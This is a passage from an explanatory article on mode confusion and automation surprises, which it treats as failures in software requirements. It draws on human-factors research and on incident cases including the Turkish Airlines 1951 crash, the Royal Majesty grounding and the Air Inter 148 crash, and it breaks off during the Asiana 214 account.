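# Mode confusion and automation surprises as requirements failures

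## Modes, mental models and software requirements

Mode confusion occurs when an automated system is in a different operating mode from the one its operator believes it is in. The operator then gives or withholds commands based on wrong expectations of how the system will behave. Psychologists first studied the problem in word processors and other simple devices. Most later research concerns airline cockpits, where investigators have linked mode confusion to several crashes, but it also affects anaesthetists, ships' crews and users of AI assistants. Accident reviewers often blame human error, but some engineers and psychologists argue that many of these accidents begin much earlier, when designers decide what the automation must do and what it must show the operator.

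### Mode errors, mode confusion and automation surprises

A mode is a state in which an automated system follows a particular set of rules, so the same input may have a different effect in another mode. On a keyboard, for example, the A key types a small letter when Caps Lock is off and a capital when it is on. Somebody who types a password without noticing that Caps Lock is on commits a mode error, an action that suits one mode but is carried out while the device is in another.

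The psychologist Donald Norman included mode errors in his 1981 classification of mistaken actions. In 1988 he explained that designers can cause more of them by changing the rules so that people must do the same thing differently in different modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, build on Norman's work and point out that a mode error happens only when a person loses track of the mode and the same action has different meanings in different modes.

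Mode confusion is the mistaken belief behind a mode error, and it can cause harm even when the operator does nothing. Unlike a word processor, which acts only when someone presses a key, a modern autopilot carries out long sequences of actions once engaged and may change mode partway through, so a crew with the wrong mode in mind may fail to intervene when they should. Sarter and Woods thought the older idea of mode error did not cover this, and they added the term mode awareness for an operator's ability to track and anticipate what the automation does.

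Automation surprise is a broader category than mode confusion. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, use "automation surprise" for any case in which an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expects. Mode confusion is a common source of such surprises, but they can occur without it. Suppose a driver follows a slow lorry with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed but slows down behind other traffic. When the lorry turns off, the car accelerates sharply. A driver who had forgotten the set speed is surprised, even though the mode has not changed and the driver knows what it is.

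Mode confusion can also go unnoticed for some time, because two modes may produce the same behaviour for a while. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) describe how this usually happens in a cockpit. A gap opens between what the crew think the automation is set up to do and what it is actually set up to do. The crew seldom notice this from the displays. They generally discover it later from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying through its target altitude or failing to begin its descent, and may then have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator does not fully understand it, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

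### What the automation in a cockpit does

An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to reach or hold values the pilot has selected with buttons and dials. Many of the best-studied cases of mode confusion concern climbs and descents, which depend on the autopilot's pitch mode, the rule it uses to raise or lower the nose. Rushby and colleagues give a simple description of three pitch modes on the DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs at the rate set on a dial, such as 2,000 feet per minute. In indicated airspeed mode, it climbs at whatever rate keeps it at a chosen speed, such as 256 knots. In altitude hold mode, it stays at its present altitude.

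The two climbing modes have no stopping point of their own, so the pilot uses altitude capture to end the climb. Dialing in a target altitude, say 5,000 feet, arms the capture. An armed mode does not steer the aircraft until a set condition holds. As the aircraft nears 5,000 feet, the autopilot switches by itself to a capture mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and on arrival it switches again, to altitude hold. If no capture is armed, the aircraft keeps climbing. Rushby and colleagues warn readers not to confuse "ALT capture", the function that the pilot arms, with "ALT CAP", the pitch mode that flies the last part of the climb.

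The autothrottle controls engine thrust and has its own modes. It must coordinate with the autopilot because an aircraft's speed depends on both thrust and how steeply it climbs or descends. In a climb at a fixed vertical speed, the autothrottle can hold the airspeed steady by adjusting thrust. If the pilot selects indicated airspeed mode instead, the autopilot holds the airspeed steady by adjusting pitch, and the autothrottle has to stop controlling airspeed. In one simulator flight that Rushby and colleagues recount, the captain pressed the airspeed button, which changed the autopilot's mode and also put the autothrottle into CLAMP mode, which leaves the throttles where they are.

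Crews follow these mode changes on the flight mode annunciator, a cockpit display with small windows that show the autopilot and autothrottle modes in a few letters each. When the aircraft in the example nears its target altitude, the armed-mode window changes from "ALT" to blank and the pitch-mode window changes to "ALT CAP". These letters are the crew's most direct evidence of which rules now apply.

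Newer airliners add a flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways a pilot could use the automation of such an aircraft to change altitude. Manufacturers present this as flexibility, since a pilot can pick the method that best fits the situation. But the pilot also has to know what each method does, how to switch between them and which one is active, and this tends to be most demanding when the crew is already busy.

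Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, did an early study of pilots' reactions to these systems. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), he followed Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines for three years. A glass cockpit has computer screens in place of most of the dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. Wiener often summed up the difficulty in the three questions he called the most common on a highly automated flight deck: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods added a fourth question, about how the crew had got into that mode.

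### Software that works as specified

Engineers who commission software write down what it must do before anyone programs it. Black-box requirements state this only in terms of the program's inputs and outputs. For altitude capture, the inputs would include the aircraft's present altitude, the altitude set on the dial and the buttons the pilot has pressed. The outputs would include the commands to the control surfaces and the letters on the annunciator. Testers can then check whether the finished program gives the required output for each input they try.

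Checking a program against its requirements cannot reveal that the requirements themselves are wrong. A program that meets its requirements will still take a dangerous action if they call for one in an unforeseen situation, and it will not show the operator necessary information if they leave it out. Both are requirements failures, because the software does what its specification says but the specification is wrong or incomplete.

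Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that software normally contributes to accidents by operating as specified. In *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, Leveson and Thomas (2023) write that in many software-related accidents, perhaps most, the software did exactly what its designers had specified. They base this judgement on long experience and give no count of cases. They also cite Tony Hoare, a pioneer of the mathematical proof of programs, who conceded in 1996 that the failures of large critical programs had nearly always come from poor analysis of requirements or poor management. Leveson and Thomas add that software design can itself cause new kinds of operator error, such as mode confusion.

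In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a paper from Leveson's group, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues analysed the descent logic of a flight management system. They started from the pilot's guide to the MD-11 airliner but made up much of the detail, so their design does not describe the real aircraft. In it, the aircraft descends along a calculated path towards an altitude where a speed limit begins to apply. If it is flying faster than that limit 750 feet above that altitude, the system displays a message about the speed limit on the unit pilots use to program the route. It then changes the target altitude, levels the aircraft off and enters a mode called Descent Path Overspeed. Once the speed has fallen to three knots below the limit, the message disappears and the descent resumes.

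The flight mode annunciator shows the same text throughout. The pilots see a message come and go, but nothing tells them that the mode has changed. The program follows its specification at every step, so more testing against that specification would find no bug. The list of required outputs is incomplete, so Rodriguez and colleagues propose adding two alerts to the requirements, "Stop Descent" and "Begin Descent". They expect these to make confusion less likely, though the automation would still change mode without a command from the crew.

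### Two models in one control loop

Leveson explains such cases with a control loop, a standard engineering idea. A controller sends commands to a process, sensors report the effect, and the controller uses the reports to choose its next commands. To choose well, the controller needs a model of how the process behaves in general and what state it is in now. An autopilot's model consists of variables and logic in its program. A person has a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves, and uses it to predict what the system will do next.

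A pilot who supervises an autopilot needs two mental models. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a control loop in which the human supervisor has one model of the controlled process, here the aircraft in flight, and another of the automation. The supervisor needs the second model because he or she acts on the aircraft mostly through the automation. Feedback keeps both models up to date. Sensors pass measurements to the automated controller, and displays show the supervisor the state of the aircraft and of the automation. If either model diverges from reality, the supervisor may give a command that would be sensible in the imagined situation but is dangerous in the actual one. An accident can then follow even though every component works and the person reasons correctly.

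In the overspeed example, the crew's model of the process is accurate because they can read from their instruments that the aircraft has levelled off. But if they believe the system is still in its ordinary descent mode, their model of the automation is wrong, and they may misjudge what it will do when the speed drops.

Mental models diverge in two ways, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. A model may be wrong or incomplete from the start, for example because the manual is wrong or incomplete. In their case study, the pilot's guide and the specification gave different conditions for the change from cruise to early descent. A model may also start out right and become wrong later because the feedback that should update it is missing or misleading. Additional controllers make divergence harder to avoid, since all their models have to agree. Sarter and Woods note that two experienced pilots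 with different habits of using the automation can each lose track of what the other has entered.

Sarter and Woods, working from psychology and studies of pilots, arrived at much the same pair of causes. They attribute problems of mode awareness to "buggy mental models" and to displays that obscure what the automation is doing. They trace both to designers, who did not foresee how much their systems would require people to know and did not help them keep track. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023), which Leveson co-wrote, also attributes mode confusion to inaccurate mental models that lead operators to take inappropriate control actions.

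### The thesis and the dispute about it

This work implies that the requirements are at fault when an operator who has completed the training and is paying attention to the displays could not have predicted what the automation did. The error is in what the designers required the automation to do or to show, and calling the event operator error misplaces the cause. The thesis does not excuse a crew that overlooked a clear and sufficient indication, and it does not apply where a program departs from its specification.

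Because the condition refers to training and displays, analysts can examine it without guessing what a particular pilot was thinking. Rushby and colleagues observe that one purpose of a training manual is to give operators an adequate mental model, so an analyst can extract a typical model from the manual and compare it with the design. A written model like this is called a user model. Leveson and the NASA researcher Everett Palmer found that they needed one when they studied an error that many pilots had reported. They concluded that a flaw in the software requirements caused the error, but they could not have identified the flaw from the software specification alone. Leveson's group has also listed six kinds of design feature that tend to mislead operators.

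Leveson herself goes further than the conditional claim. In the magazine article *Making Automation Work* she says that "there is no such thing as operator error" and blames systems that nobody designed as a whole. Few people in the industry would accept that, and many dispute the milder version too. Woods and Sarter report that designers, when shown a breakdown between crew and automation, often reply that the system "performed as designed" or that the pilots behaved erratically. Only the first reply is compatible with the milder thesis. They also quote a commentator, La Burthe, who in 1997 attributed crashes of "trouble free aircraft" to clear misuse of automation. Woods and Sarter themselves treat these events as failures of coordination between people and machines, to which design, training and operating procedures all contribute, and they reject the choice between human error and excessive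 automation.

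## Mode changes the operator did not command

An indirect mode change is a mode change that the automation makes without an explicit command from the operator. The software continually checks conditions that its designers specified, such as a height, a speed or the loss of a signal, and switches to another set of rules when they all hold. The operator may have done nothing, or may have given a command for another purpose that happened to meet the last condition.

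Most indirect mode changes are useful. A pilot who arms altitude capture wants the autopilot to level the aircraft off without further help. But operators can foresee the change only if they know the conditions that trigger it and the values the program is using to evaluate them. Otherwise they depend on the display, which may show the change as a few letters on a small screen or, as in the Descent Path Overspeed design, not show it.

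### An altitude capture that cancelled itself

A NASA study by Everett Palmer describes the simulator flight in which a captain's button press put the autothrottle into CLAMP mode. Twenty-two airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and Palmer reported five cases in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. He called this one the "kill-the-capture bust". A bust is pilots' slang for climbing through an assigned altitude. Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002) reproduces Palmer's narrative with slight rewording.

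The crew had broken off a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain dialled 5,000 into the altitude window, which armed altitude capture, then selected vertical speed mode with a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute and set the autothrottle to hold 256 knots. During the climb, the captain called for the crew to retract the flaps and then the slats, which give the wings extra lift at low speed.

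As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain pressed the airspeed button. The autopilot changed to indicated airspeed mode, and the capture stayed armed. Three seconds later the autopilot began to level the aircraft off and changed to capture mode by itself. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode and ended the level-off.

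The aircraft went through 5,000 feet still climbing at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain remarked, then pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the autothrottle. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning repeated the word "altitude". The flight mode annunciator had changed as follows:

| Event | Pitch-mode window | Armed-mode window |
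|---|---|---|
| Captain sets 5,000 feet and selects vertical speed | VERT SPD | ALT |
| Captain presses the airspeed button at about 4,000 feet | IAS | ALT |
| Three seconds later, autopilot begins the level-off | ALT CAP | blank |
| A tenth of a second later, captain turns the vertical speed wheel | VERT SPD | blank |
| Above 5,000 feet, captain presses altitude hold | ALT HLD | blank |

The overshoot happens because the autopilot disarms the altitude capture when it enters its capture mode. While the capture is armed, a pilot who switches between vertical speed and airspeed modes, or turns either dial, changes only how the aircraft climbs to its target altitude. Once the autopilot enters capture mode, only that mode will stop the climb. If the pilot selects another climbing mode before the aircraft reaches the target, the aircraft climbs past it.

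So the captain's explanation was wrong. The capture had armed and the level-off had begun, but the turn of the wheel ended it. A few seconds earlier, the same turn would have changed the rate of climb and left the 5,000-foot limit in place. Afterwards, the pitch-mode window showed the same letters as it had at the start of the climb. As Rushby points out, the annunciator's only sign that the aircraft would not stop was the missing "ALT" in the other window.

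Nobody could have read the new mode and stopped a hand already moving towards the wheel within a tenth of a second. *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, an outline of the incident, puts the captain even less at fault. In that version the pilot wanted a gentler level-off and checked the altimeter, the vertical speed indicator and the annunciator before reaching for the wheel, and the mode changed during the reach. Palmer's narrative as Rushby gives it does not mention this check, so the check is less certain than the timings. After the wheel turned, the crew had about a quarter of a minute in which they could have noticed the blank window, but they noticed the altitude instead.

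One simulator flight cannot show how common the error is, but many pilots had also reported it outside the simulator. Leveson and Palmer traced it to a flaw in the software requirements. It also became a standard test case for computer searches of autopilot logic, including Rushby's.

Real aircraft have also changed mode in unwelcome ways. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists several cases from a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), three of them from 1994. At Manchester, a Boeing 757 entered altitude capture mode shortly after take-off. The autothrottle reduced power while the flight director, the display that shows pilots how to steer, indicated that they should raise the nose, and the aircraft lost speed until the crew pitched down. At Toulouse, an Airbus A330 changed unexpectedly to its altitude-acquire mode during a simulated engine failure. That mode had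 no protection against excessive pitch, and the aircraft went out of control and crashed, killing people on board. Near Paris Orly, an Airbus A310 exceeded the speed limit for its flap setting, which triggered a change of mode and an increase in power. The aircraft stalled before the crew recovered it. Each entry is a few lines long and establishes the sequence of events, but not what the crew believed at the time.

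### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

A faulty sensor led to an indirect mode change on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. On 25 February 2009 the Boeing 737-800, arriving from Istanbul with 135 people on board, crashed into a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam Schiphol Airport. All three pilots, another crew member and five passengers died. The official report is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

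A 737-800 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a reflected radio signal. The left one supplied the captain's display and the autothrottle. The right one supplied the first officer's display and the right-hand autopilot, which was flying the aircraft. The autothrottle would switch to the right altimeter only if the system marked the left reading as unusable. On this flight the left altimeter gave wrong readings from shortly after take-off, and during the approach it showed minus 8 feet. The system classed that value as valid, so the autothrottle kept using it.

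Just before touchdown a 737's autothrottle normally enters a mode called "retard flare" and pulls the thrust levers back to idle. It does so when four conditions hold:

- the radio height is below 27 feet
- the flaps are extended by more than 12.5 degrees
- the autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed
- the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one.

None of these conditions compares the two altimeters. By the time the aircraft was flying level at 2,000 feet with its flaps at position 15, the false height had already satisfied the first condition, and only the last, still unmet, kept the engines out of landing mode.

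Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway without first telling the crew to descend, so it met the glide path, the ideal line down to the runway, from above. To reach it, the crew selected vertical speed mode with a descent of 1,400 feet per minute. The autothrottle immediately responded by entering retard flare, a landing mode the crew had not commanded, and reduced the engines to idle.

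Both pilots' displays now showed "RETARD" as the autothrottle's mode. They had other clues as well. The captain's display had shown a height of minus 8 feet, a landing gear alarm had sounded five times during the approach, and the safety pilot, a third pilot observing the training flight, remarked that they had a radio altimeter failure. The captain agreed. But neither the pilots' manuals nor their training explained what such a failure would do to the autothrottle. At first, the aircraft also behaved as they expected, since it had to slow down and descend to reach the glide path, and idle thrust is normal for that.

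Once the aircraft was on the glide path, its autopilot and autothrottle worked against each other, according to *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010), a summary of the investigation in a Flight Safety Foundation magazine. The autopilot, which had the correct height, kept raising the nose to stay on the path as the aircraft slowed, while the autothrottle held the engines at idle. The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at about 750 feet, while the crew were still doing the landing checklist. At 126 knots the frame of the airspeed indicator changed colour and began to flash. Nobody reacted until the stick shaker, which vibrates the control columns to warn of an approaching stall, went off at about 460 feet, 24 seconds after the speed fell below 144 knots.

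The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, and the captain took over the controls. The autothrottle was still engaged in retard flare mode, which pulls the levers back as soon as a pilot stops pushing, and it returned them to idle. Nine seconds after the warning began, one of the pilots pushed them fully forward, but by then the aircraft had stalled and, at about 350 feet, was too low to recover.

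The Dutch Safety Board attributed the early loss of thrust to the altimeter and the autothrottle. It attributed the stall to the crew's failure to monitor speed and pitch and to carry out the recovery procedure correctly. It added that the crew should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing for the landing. But it also concluded that the cockpit's indications and warnings were not enough to ensure that a crew recognised such a loss of speed early. Dekker's study commissioned for the inquiry, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), classes the crash as an automation surprise and examines how training leaves pilots with what Sarter and Woods had called "buggy mental models".

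Boeing already knew that the autothrottle could do this. In 2004 its safety review board discussed two flights on which negative radio heights had triggered retard flare, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, the board decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had adequate warning and time to intervene. Some evidence supports that view. The crash aircraft had similar faults on each of the two previous days, and both crews continued safely after disconnecting the autothrottle. Investigators later learned of four more cases, all of which ended in safe landings. But those four happened after the accident, when crews might have heard about it, and the aircraft were already established on the glide path, so nothing disguised the loss of thrust. Even if most crews notice such a mode change in easy conditions, it can still cause a fatal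 accident when conditions hide it.

The Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing to consider giving pilots a procedure for radio altimeter failures in flight. Since 2004, a guide that crews and mechanics consult before departure had told them not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for an approach if a radio altimeter was out of order. Boeing declined to extend this to failures in flight. It replied that a checklist has to start from a failure that pilots can readily identify, and this one raised no alert. It added that the correct response might differ between aircraft of the same model in ways pilots could not see. Boeing's objection to a checklist is reasonable, but it also means that the crew could not be the main safeguard. If the automation does not recognise the fault and the pilots have no reliable way to do so, the remedy has to be in the software's requirements.

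A week after the crash, Boeing sent the known facts to every airline flying the 737. The Dutch Safety Board later recommended that Boeing make the radio altimeters more reliable, and that the American and European regulators have the autothrottle's response to false heights evaluated and improved. It also asked Boeing and the regulators to assess an audible low-speed warning and make it compulsory if it proved effective. Its other recommendations covered stall training, air traffic control and fault reporting. Pilots had often not reported altimeter problems that cleared up by themselves.

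### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The aircraft near Schiphol crashed less than two minutes after the mode change. Aboard the cruise ship Royal Majesty, a navigation receiver changed mode about an hour after the ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995, and nobody on the bridge realised it until the following night. By then the ship had run aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) contains an unusually detailed account of the assumptions built into each device about the others.

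In navigation mode, the ship's autopilot steered along a programmed route using positions from a satellite navigation (GPS) receiver. It corrected for wind and current, which required accurate positions. Shortly after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose and the receiver lost the satellite signals. The cruise line had configured it to fall back automatically on dead reckoning, which estimates position from an earlier position plus the ship's heading and speed. The fallback made sense when the manufacturer, Raytheon, designed the receiver in the 1980s, before the satellite system was fully operational. But dead reckoning did not account for the east-northeasterly wind and sea pushing the ship sideways, so the estimated position stayed on the planned route while the ship drifted west of it.

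When the receiver changed mode, it gave a one-second series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm. From then on its small screen showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite solution. It also had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The watch officers all knew what the letters meant, but testified that they had not seen them during their watches. Throughout the voyage they had copied positions from the same screen onto a chart every hour.

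The autopilot, made by the German company STN Atlas, stayed in navigation mode throughout, and its display showed the ship on course. The two manufacturers had made different assumptions about a shared standard for sending data between marine instruments. Raytheon's receiver labeled its messages as coming from a GPS device in both of its modes and used a separate part of the message to mark the data as invalid. STN Atlas's designers assumed that a device with a GPS label would send only GPS positions, and that without satellites it would leave the position blank, stop transmitting, send a special status message or keep repeating the same position. The Royal Majesty's receiver instead sent plausible positions that moved along the route, and the autopilot, which was not programmed to read the invalid marker, accepted them.

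Both devices had worked as designed. STN Atlas told the investigators that during the ship's construction it had learned that Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, would be the backup if satellite data failed. Nobody had told it that the receiver would switch to dead reckoning. The requirements failure was therefore in the interface between the two products, and each could have passed a test against its own specification.

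The autopilot did have an alarm for bad position data, which sounded loudly if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate by more than a set distance, 200 metres on this voyage. This worked for the brief satellite faults that the crew had met before, which made the radar map jump about the screen. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed instruments and were almost identical, so comparing them could not expose the error. The ship's Loran-C receiver was working and gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. Comparing the two receivers could have exposed the error, but the autopilot could use only one position source at a time and was not designed to compare them. The 737 also had a second, accurate instrument on board that the autothrottle did not use.

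The NTSB attributed the officers' inattention partly to their earlier experience. Satellite faults had usually set off the position alarm, so the crew had come to rely on it and stopped monitoring the receiver's screen. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had warned of this inversion of primary and backup indicators in 1980. The map display was also persuasive, since a detailed map with the ship on its planned track is much more noticeable than a few letters on the receiver's small screen.

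That does not explain everything that happened on the bridge. As the ship neared the traffic lanes off Nantucket, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the entrance buoy and did not confirm it by eye. The target was probably another buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer took the next watch and never saw the second buoy, but told the master that he had. Lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead, and the second officer did not act on either report. The depth alarm would have sounded several times before the grounding, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero. The NTSB concluded that both officers had failed to observe good watchkeeping practice.

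It therefore attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them in it, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and in its operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to respond to signs that the ship was off course. Weak international standards for training and for the design and testing of such systems contributed. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* objected that this finding stressed automation and almost ignored basic seamanship. The objection is hard to sustain because the finding includes the second officer's inaction as a cause, though the magazine is right that ordinary seamanship would have kept the ship off the shoal. Showing the crew the ship's true position would also have prevented the grounding, so it took failures in both the design and the watchkeeping.

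In August 1995, two months after the grounding, the NTSB urged the US Coast Guard, industry bodies and STN Atlas to alert ship operators and have them look for similar failure modes in their own bridge systems. It later recorded all five urgent recommendations as acted on. Standards changed more slowly. In 1995 the American and international bodies responsible for marine electronics agreed on a common version of the data standard. The international body submitted a first draft performance standard for integrated bridge systems in July 1996, and the investigators expected it to be in use by about 1999.

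## One control or display with several meanings

Automation can also mislead an operator without changing mode on its own. An interface is ambiguous when the same control setting or displayed number means different things in different modes. Automation is inconsistent when it does something in almost every mode but not in one, so the operator learns a rule from experience that is only usually true. Investigators thought an ambiguous number was the most likely explanation for the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. At San Francisco in 2013, the crew of a Boeing 777 that crashed had relied on a speed protection that did not work in the mode they were in, though Boeing disputes that the design contributed to the crash.

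### Air Inter flight 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148 from Lyon was approaching Strasbourg in darkness, with no view of the ground. The crew began their final descent at the correct distance from the airport, but at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. Just under a minute later, with the autopilot still engaged, the aircraft hit a wooded mountain. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

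The A320's autopilot gave pilots two ways to specify a descent, according to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). One was vertical speed mode, as on older airliners. The other was flight path angle mode, which no earlier aircraft had and which let the pilot choose the slope of the descent in degrees. Both modes used the same knob and small window. The window left off the last two zeros of a vertical speed, so 3,300 feet per minute appeared as 33, while an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as 3.3. Letters beside the number identified the mode, but they were a third the size of the digits.

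| | Vertical speed mode | Flight path angle mode |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in the window | 33 | 3.3 |
| Meaning | 3,300 feet per minute | 3.3 degrees |
| One click of the knob | 100 feet per minute | 0.1 degrees |
| Rate of descent at 140 knots | 3,300 feet per minute | about 820 feet per minute |

The last row follows from trigonometry. An aircraft's rate of descent is its ground speed multiplied by the tangent of its descent angle. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed, it covers about 14,200 feet a minute. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058, so it would descend at roughly 820 feet per minute, a quarter of the rate the autopilot flew. Over the three or so nautical miles between the start of the descent and the mountain, the aircraft would have lost about 1,050 feet on a 3.3-degree slope, but it lost nearly 2,400.

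A button in the middle of the control panel switched between the two modes and also changed how the autopilot steered. It paired vertical speed with heading, the direction the nose points, and flight path angle with track, the direction the aircraft moves over the ground. Airbus meant these pairings to give pilots two coherent ways of flying, but a pilot who switched between heading and track also changed what the number in the vertical window meant.

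Air Inter's procedure called for switching the autopilot to track and flight path angle mode before the final turn. On this flight the controller was giving the crew radar headings, and the captain may have postponed the switch to make them easier to follow. He had already announced a descent angle of 3.3 degrees in his briefing. The flight data indicate that the autopilot almost certainly stayed in heading and vertical speed mode until the crash.

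### Why nobody caught the error

Instructors often saw trainees confuse the two modes on the A320, and crews usually noticed quickly. This crew was less likely than most to notice. The captain had flown 162 hours on the type and the co-pilot 61, and both had previously flown aircraft designed in the 1960s. The radar guidance had also left them to the left of the approach path, so they were busy correcting their course while preparing the aircraft to land. The cockpit recording contains no remark about the rate of descent, and neither pilot called out the required height checks.

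The displays were a weak safeguard. Airbus taught pilots to check their control panel selections on the main flight display, which showed the selected speed, heading and altitude but not the selected vertical speed or angle. The display named the active mode and put a box around the name for ten seconds after a change, but the investigators calculated that a pilot could read the name only when looking almost directly at it.

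The vertical speed indicator showed the actual rate of descent, but its needle stopped at 2,000 feet per minute. Beyond that, the instrument turned amber and displayed the rate in hundreds of feet, which would have been 33 for this descent. It stayed amber for about 40 seconds. The investigators doubted whether either pilot had ever seen this indication, even in training. The captain noticed that the aircraft was flying too fast and extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, without asking why it was accelerating. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which French rules did not then require.

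### How certain the cause is

The commission of investigation never established why the autopilot received a command for 3,300 feet per minute. No device recorded what the control panel displayed or which buttons the pilots pressed. The commission therefore tested each possible explanation against the flight data, the voice recording and the wreckage, and could not rule out three of them.

It considered two of them "quite probable". The captain may have believed the autopilot was in flight path angle mode, either because he forgot to switch or because he pressed an identical button nearby that changed the altitude units from feet to metres. Or he may have known he was in vertical speed mode and dialled in the digits from his briefing without thinking about what they represented. Only the first is mode confusion in the strict sense, but the resemblance between 33 and 3.3 contributes to the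 error either way.

The remaining explanation was a fault in the control panel, which the commission called very improbable but could not rule out. Either the mode button had failed, or the panel had sent the autopilot a different number from the one the captain selected. The suspicion had some basis, because eight months after the accident a defective memory chip in another Air Inter A320 corrupted selected descent values three times. But the commission put the frequency of such faults at about one in a million flying hours, against about one in 100,000 for mode errors that crews failed to notice for some time. A corrupted number would also have had to match the briefed digits by coincidence. A failed button would not have required that coincidence, because the captain would have set 3.3 and seen 33. The display would therefore have mattered in that case too.

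The commission wrote that it could not demonstrate a direct link between the layout of the controls and the accident, a caveat that summaries often omit. It nevertheless concluded that the layout made such errors more likely under a sudden heavy workload, and that the presentation of the vertical flight path could not alert a crew who had made one.

Similar errors had occurred before. Gawron lists an A320 that nearly landed three miles short of Gatwick in July 1988 because its crew wanted a three-degree descent but had left the autopilot in vertical speed mode. At San Diego in June 1990, an A320 pilot set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees and corrected the error only after descending below the minimum altitude. The French commission found that the industry learned well from technical faults but poorly from operational ones, because airlines seldom analysed operational incidents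 and usually did not pass the results to the manufacturer.

French regulators warned airlines about the confusion within weeks of the crash, and in April 1992 Air Inter stopped pairing two pilots who were new to the A320. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed with four digits, so a pilot who dials a remembered "three three" in the wrong mode now sees a number that doesn't look like an angle. The two modes still share a knob and the mode button is still separate, so the change helps only a pilot who looks at the window.

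### A rule that usually holds

Pilots also encounter inconsistent behaviour in routine flying. For *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots a questionnaire about events in which automation had surprised a crew while working properly. In one event, air traffic control assigns a new runway and the pilot enters it correctly in the flight management computer, but the aircraft continues on its old heading and never joins the new approach.

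This happens because the computer builds an approach from the runway. Changing the runway can therefore leave a gap in the programmed path, and the computer may respond by keeping the last valid heading. If the pilot makes the change before reaching a point that both approaches share, the aircraft follows the new route, so the same entry can work on one flight and fail on another.

Of the 89 pilots who gave usable answers about this event, 29 per cent gave only acceptable explanations and 58 per cent gave no acceptable explanation. 83 per cent gave only acceptable explanations of an event in which an aircraft turned too sharply towards the radio beam leading to the runway and overshot it. A pilot flying by hand would face the same difficulty there. The comparison does not isolate the effect of inconsistency, because the runway event also depends on data that the cockpit does not display.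 Flying experience did not predict who could explain the events, so pilots do not seem to learn the exceptions simply by flying more.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco in clear weather, killing three of the 291 passengers. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) traces the aircraft's loss of speed to a mode that the pilot had entered without realising what it would do.

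The pilot flying was an experienced captain training on the 777, and the pilot monitoring him was on his first flight as an instructor. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the trainee had never flown a visual approach in a real 777 without the radio beam that marks the correct descent path, and he felt stressed about doing so. Air traffic control had asked the crew to keep up their speed until five nautical miles from the runway, and at that point the aircraft was well above the correct path.

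To descend faster, the trainee selected flight level change speed, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. Less than a minute earlier, he had set 3,000 feet there in case they had to abandon the landing. William Bramble, an NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said the trainee had apparently forgotten this. Because the aircraft was below 3,000 feet, the automation began to climb. The trainee disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and lowered the nose.

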